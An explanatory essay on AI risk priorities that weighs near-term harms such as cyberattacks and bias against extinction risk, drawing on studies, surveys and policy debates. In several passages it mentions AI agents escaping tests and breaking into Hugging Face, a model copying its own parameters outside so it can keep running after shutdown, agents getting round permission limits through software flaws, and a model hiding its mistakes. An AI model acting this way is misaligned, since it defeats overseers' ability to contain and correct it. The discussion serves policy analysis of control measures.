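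Timing also affects ordinary cost-benefit analysis. At a discount rate of 7% a year, saving a life in 100 years counts for about 1/870 as much as saving one now, but saving a life in 12 years counts for nearly half as much. Preventing a catastrophe in 2038 is therefore worth almost 400 times as much as preventing the same catastrophe a century from now. An earlier date could lead a government that once had good reason to rank extinction below next year's cyberattacks to reverse that ranking, even if it still thought extinction equally likely and equally bad.

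Lead time (how long a measure takes to become useful) matters even if dangerous AI is far away. A hospital can install a software update this month, but a treaty on AI needs trained inspectors, reliable ways to check compliance, and governments that trust both. If the United States and China needed ten years to develop all this, they would have to start by 2028 to be ready by 2038, and it would already be too late to be ready by 2031.

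During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to prove to each other that they were destroying bombers. Eventually someone thought of sawing the aircraft in half on the runway and leaving the pieces where spy planes could see them. Ord gives this example because he thinks people dismiss similar checks on AI chips after far too little thought. He also thinks it would be a mistake for everyone to concentrate on work that brings quick results. A five-year project might lose a fifth or a half of its expected value because advanced AI could arrive before it is finished, but it may still be the better choice if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as quicker work.

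The main risk of starting early is preparing for the wrong thing. Early writers on recursive self-improvement imagined a single program repeatedly rewriting its own code, but it now involves thousands of researchers and AI systems working together. Some of the work done now for 2038 will likewise prove useless because AI will develop differently than expected. Training inspectors and working out how to verify agreements are more likely to remain useful than writing detailed rules for a particular kind of AI, because they would apply to many kinds.

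The World Internet Conference report suggests setting priorities by the kind of response a risk needs. It describes misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns because they already cause harm, and it recommends quick containment for harms that are frequent and spread fast. For harms that may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends that before anyone deploys a system, developers test it for dangerous abilities and make sure people can shut it down. Under this approach, a government can spend most of this year's money on preventing and containing cyberattacks while starting the slow work on extinction risk now.

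## Does work on near-term risks help or hinder protection against extinction?

Most work on near-term risks also gives some protection against extinction, because measures that keep out criminals can obstruct runaway AI agents too. But that protection has gaps, particularly inside AI companies, and some near-term work could make loss of control more likely by speeding up AI development. People often confuse the question of whether this work protects against extinction with whether worrying about one risk leaves less attention for another. A minister's measures against hackers might reduce the risk of extinction even if she thinks only about hackers, and might fail to reduce it even if she worries about all the risks equally.

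### Does talk of extinction distract people from present harms?

In May 2023 many leading AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The journal *Nature* objected in an editorial that advised people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" (quoted by the philosopher Price in *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). The editors also suspected that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

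*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay from the same year by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, explained how the distraction might happen. Governments can pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people tend to pick up one another's worries. Time spent on extinction therefore has to come from work on other problems, such as surveillance or lost jobs. Richards and colleagues did not want research on extinction to stop, but they thought the risk from AI should rank well below nuclear war. They compared it to the risk of an asteroid strike, on which governments spend little because it is so unlikely, though it is a known existential risk.

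People who call extinction risk a distraction disagree about which problems it distracts from. Richards and colleagues wanted more attention for privacy, biased decisions and workers, as well as cybersecurity. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords also thought the apocalyptic fears were exaggerated, but the urgent dangers it listed were mostly security threats, including cyberattacks and terrorist content.

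Price replies to the *Nature* editors that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. For a risk to the whole species, he suggests a crude upper limit of about one in ten million, the rate of serious accidents per flight in commercial aviation. Hardly anyone can be confident that the risk from AI is that low, so this is a good reason to give extinction some attention, but it doesn't show that doing so takes nothing away from other work.

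Other critics doubt that the warnings are sincere. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argued that if the executives who signed the statement thought their current systems or the next ones might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres. In autumn 2026, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* described extinction as a story that the AI industry had imposed. Commercial motives are a good reason to check companies' claims about their products, but they can't easily explain AISI's warning to the prime minister that November, because AISI doesn't sell AI.

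### What experiments show about attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They randomly assigned some participants to read five headlines and opening lines about AI's existential risks, and others to read about its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the average ratings.

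| Experiment (2024) | Participants | AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | Impact of immediate harms (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 in the US | +0.28 | +0.18 | Not reported |
| May | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Not reported | Not reported | −0.42 |
| June | 4,800 in the US | +0.25 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential risk more seriously without making them think AI less capable of immediate harm. If anything, their rating of AI's capacity for immediate harm rose too, though the rise in June was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

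The exception was the May experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the same adjustment. The larger June experiment did not reproduce the drop. Its result implies a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with at most a small reduction. Participants in June also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

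*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post, goes too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction charge is false. In the University of Zurich's summary, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Her participants read a few headlines and could raise both ratings without giving anything up. A minister with room for one more bill has to choose between present and long-term risks, as does a research council with one grant left. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions that the experiments leave open.

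To answer those questions, researchers would have to track budgets, laws and committee time as interest in each risk rose and fell. Some evidence from 2023 suggests that concern about present harms did not collapse. President Biden's executive order that October, five months after the extinction statement, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. This evidence is weak because present harms might have received even more attention and funding if nobody had mentioned extinction.

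Public concern about near-term harms might help prevent extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that public concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health, whereas warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. Worried voters might support a regulator that also watches for loss of control over AI, or they might be satisfied with a law that addresses only jobs.

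### Does a focus on security push out everything else?

The opposite charge is that governments focus so much on weapons and hackers that they neglect loss of control. AISI is a useful test case because ministers publicly narrowed its focus in 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* described the new focus as limited to harms with a clear perpetrator, which would exclude harm from a runaway agent that nobody directs.

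AISI's hacking tests nevertheless produced some of the best evidence on loss of control, though partly by accident. An institute interested only in hacking scores might have repaired its test network without investigating further.

In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* supported policymakers' shift away from existential risk while resources were limited, but argued that they still needed to understand the threat. This position has been harder to defend since agents broke into Hugging Face.

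Governments have a weaker answer to the complaint that focusing on these three risks crowds out work on discrimination, lost jobs and concentrated power. LBC reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, was "deeply concerned" when ministers took bias out of AISI's remit. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, the government replied that the technology department was dealing with bias through other programmes, such as a scheme to support new ways of reducing discrimination. A scheme that supports outside projects can't replace an institute with its own technical experts, though dividing the work is reasonable if the other programmes can do their share.

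Concentrated power is also missing from the governments' short list, although the experts in last year's Delphi survey put it among the five most severe risks. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously but think that extreme positions on superintelligence undermine good governance, and they would rather ask who is accountable for AI. If a faulty system refuses a woman a mortgage, she needs someone who has to explain and correct the decision, which hacking tests and checks on DNA orders don't provide.

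### Which measures work against which risks?

Competition for attention matters less when one measure reduces several risks. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Whether it does depends on the measure. The ratings in this table are rough judgements.

| Measure | Cyberattacks | Biological weapons | Unrequested actions | Permanent loss of control |
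|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | Some help | Some help | Some help | Some help |
| Incident reporting | Much | Little | Much | Some |
| Protecting a model's parameters | Some | Some | Little | Some |
| Limits on agents' permissions | Little | Little | Much | Some |
| Screening DNA orders | None | Much | Little | Little |
| Software patching | Much | Little | Some | Some |
| Limits on the pace of AI development | Some | Some | Some | Much |

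Independent testing helps with a risk only if the testers look for it and somebody can act on what they find. A team that tests how well a model answers questions about viruses learns nothing about whether the model hides its mistakes. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that AI companies test one another's models, because each company overlooks different problems.

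Felstead also wants companies to tell one another about incidents and near misses. If one company's agent escapes through a flaw in software that other companies also use, they can fix the flaw before their own agents find it. Near misses matter most for loss of control, because people can't learn from a permanent loss after it happens. Reporting helps less with biological weapons, because there have been few incidents to report.

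Someone who steals a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. A model that copied its own parameters to an outside computer could keep running after its developer switched off the original. Limiting the company's outgoing traffic can slow both kinds of copying. At one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes of parameters takes 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. But such precautions are useless once a developer publishes the parameters.

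Limiting permissions is the simplest protection against unrequested actions. If the café owner lets her agent read her insurance policy but not cancel it, the agent can't leave her uninsured. An agent could get around this limit through a flaw in the software that enforces it, so patching helps to contain agents as well as keep out criminals. Neither measure protects much against an AI system that people have willingly put in charge of a power grid.

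Screening DNA orders works no matter who places them, so it could stop an AI system as well as a sect from obtaining a pathogen. It blocks only one route to extinction, and it doesn't help against chemical weapons.

Limiting the pace of development is the most direct of these measures against loss of control, because it gives researchers time to learn how to control stronger systems. It works poorly if only one company slows down, but competitors that agree to delay a product can look like a cartel. Felstead points out that the possibility of a case under antitrust law (the law against restricting competition) may deter them even if they would win. He wants new legislation or official guidance to clarify what kinds of cooperation are allowed.

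Some measures against extinction make other harms worse. Richards and colleagues give the example of restricting open-weight models, which might help prevent an AI system from spreading beyond human control but could also strengthen monopolies and make AI harder to inspect.

A government that adopted every measure in the table except the last would make it harder for an AI system to escape and do damage, but would do little to slow companies' development of systems that might be able to escape.

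### Where the aims conflict

A hospital that uses AI to find flaws in its software wants a better model than its attackers have. Officials who worry about cyberattacks therefore have reason to want stronger models soon, and to make them widely available. But the skills that make a model good at finding flaws could also help it get around the limits placed on it, and sales to defenders help pay for the next model. Governments can reduce this conflict by giving defenders existing models instead of asking for more powerful ones, but they can't remove it, because open-weight models catch up within months and defenders then lose their advantage.

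Secrecy creates another conflict, because a full account of how a model helped with a pathogen, or how an agent broke out of a test, could help the next attacker. But without enough detail, outsiders can't tell whether a company's reassurances are justified. The American testing centre has already stopped publishing its research. In Britain, the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* criticised AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards military and national-security uses of AI, which carry serious risks of their own.

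A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the number of attempts and the conclusion, and to show the dangerous details only to vetted outsiders. METR's investigation at OpenAI worked roughly like this, and the public learned a great deal from it. But it left out the agents' training, which matters most for judging whether the next model will do the same.

National-security language can also encourage a race. The Center for AI Policy observes that American policymakers want to stop China from catching up. Suppose two developers each need three months to test a model properly. If both test, neither falls behind, but if only one does, it loses three months. Each may skip the tests for fear that the other will, even though both would prefer that everyone tested. Felstead calls this a race to the bottom on safety.

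Concern for national security can lead to an agreement instead of a race. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, each for the sake of its own safety. A government has much more reason to negotiate if it regards a rival's runaway AI as a threat to its own citizens than if it thinks only about who will have the best model.

### Could smaller harms add up to an existential catastrophe?

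*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) questions the division between near-term and existential risks. Most writers on AI and extinction have imagined what Kasirzadeh calls a decisive catastrophe, in which a superintelligent system abruptly ruins everything. Kasirzadeh also describes an accumulative catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

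Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and people keep quiet because they are under constant surveillance. Criminals routinely hack household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, distrust hampers every attempt to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

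The danger comes from how the earlier harms interact, since none would have ended civilisation alone. Separate risk assessments can miss these interactions. Suppose electricity, banking, hospitals and government each have a 10% chance of failing in a bad year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.01%. If each failure doubles the chance of the next, the chance that all four fail is 0.64% (10% × 20% × 40% × 80%), 64 times as high.

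One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites COVID-19 as evidence of how quickly a local crisis can become global. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent, and the world did recover from the pandemic. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that the idea needs further testing, for example through computer simulations. Until someone shows why survivors could not rebuild, the accumulative route is a better argument for catastrophic risk than for existential risk.

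*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the more modest and more defensible claim that near-term harms from AI may make other existential risks worse, even if they could not cause an existential catastrophe on their own. For example, people who no longer believe official announcements might ignore a true warning about an engineered virus, and governments that can't trust each other's information would struggle to agree on limits for AI.

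If this is right, some work on false information or concentrated power also protects against extinction. But almost any social problem could make a later disaster worse, so calling them all existential risk factors wouldn't help a minister judge which work protects most.

Kasirzadeh thinks decisive catastrophes and accumulating harms need different institutions. Central control of advanced AI, similar to the control of nuclear weapons, would guard against a decisive catastrophe. A network of regulators, each watching its own sector and sharing signs of trouble, would guard against accumulating harms. The network would be useful even if smaller harms could never end civilisation, because it would also help prevent ordinary crises.

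### Could people with different priorities cooperate?

In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested that people worried about near-term and long-term harms could cooperate without settling their argument. They borrowed a legal idea called an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example, because countries with very different beliefs accepted the same list of rights. Such agreements suit problems that are urgent when nobody expects to resolve the deeper dispute soon.

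In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggest also using the methods that companies use to manage risk. People would place each risk on a grid by likelihood and impact, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A chemical company, for instance, can prevent spills this year while preparing for a future in which its carbon-heavy business is no longer possible.

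Sætra and Danaher accept that some critics would refuse to take part. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Others think choosing which risks to put on the grid is itself political.

People could readily agree on DNA screening even if their reasons differ. An official who fears terrorists and a philosopher who fears extinction both want suppliers to run the same checks. They could also agree on incident reporting, provided they settle who may read the reports. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan looked for a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and AI safety researchers after that summer's incidents. The two groups could probably agree on tighter permissions for agents, since both want to prevent another break-in.

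The approach fails on whether to give defenders stronger models and whether to limit the pace of development, because people disagree about the policies themselves. They could all sign a promise of "responsible development", but it would only hide the dispute. Stix and Maas warned against such vague agreements, and also warned that an agreement may fail as AI changes. Two groups that both support giving hospitals a hacking model today might disagree about its successor if that model could also do most of a company's AI research.

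The risk grid also handles these conflicts poorly. Estimates of extinction risk vary so widely that people would put it in very different places on the grid. The grid also scores each risk separately, so it could show that a stronger model reduces the danger from hackers without showing that the same model makes loss of control more likely. Sætra and Danaher do say that responses to different risks should fit together. Officials could work towards this by recording how each proposed measure affects every other risk on the grid, though they would still have to decide which risk mattered more.

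People might be able to agree on a condition for pausing AI development even if they disagree about how fast it should go. Felstead lists an agreement among companies to pause if a model crosses a set safety threshold. Someone who wants better cyber defences could accept this because development would continue until then, and someone who fears extinction could accept it because development would stop in time. Both would need to trust the tests for whether a model has crossed the threshold, so they would have to agree in advance on how much of the results governments and companies could keep secret.
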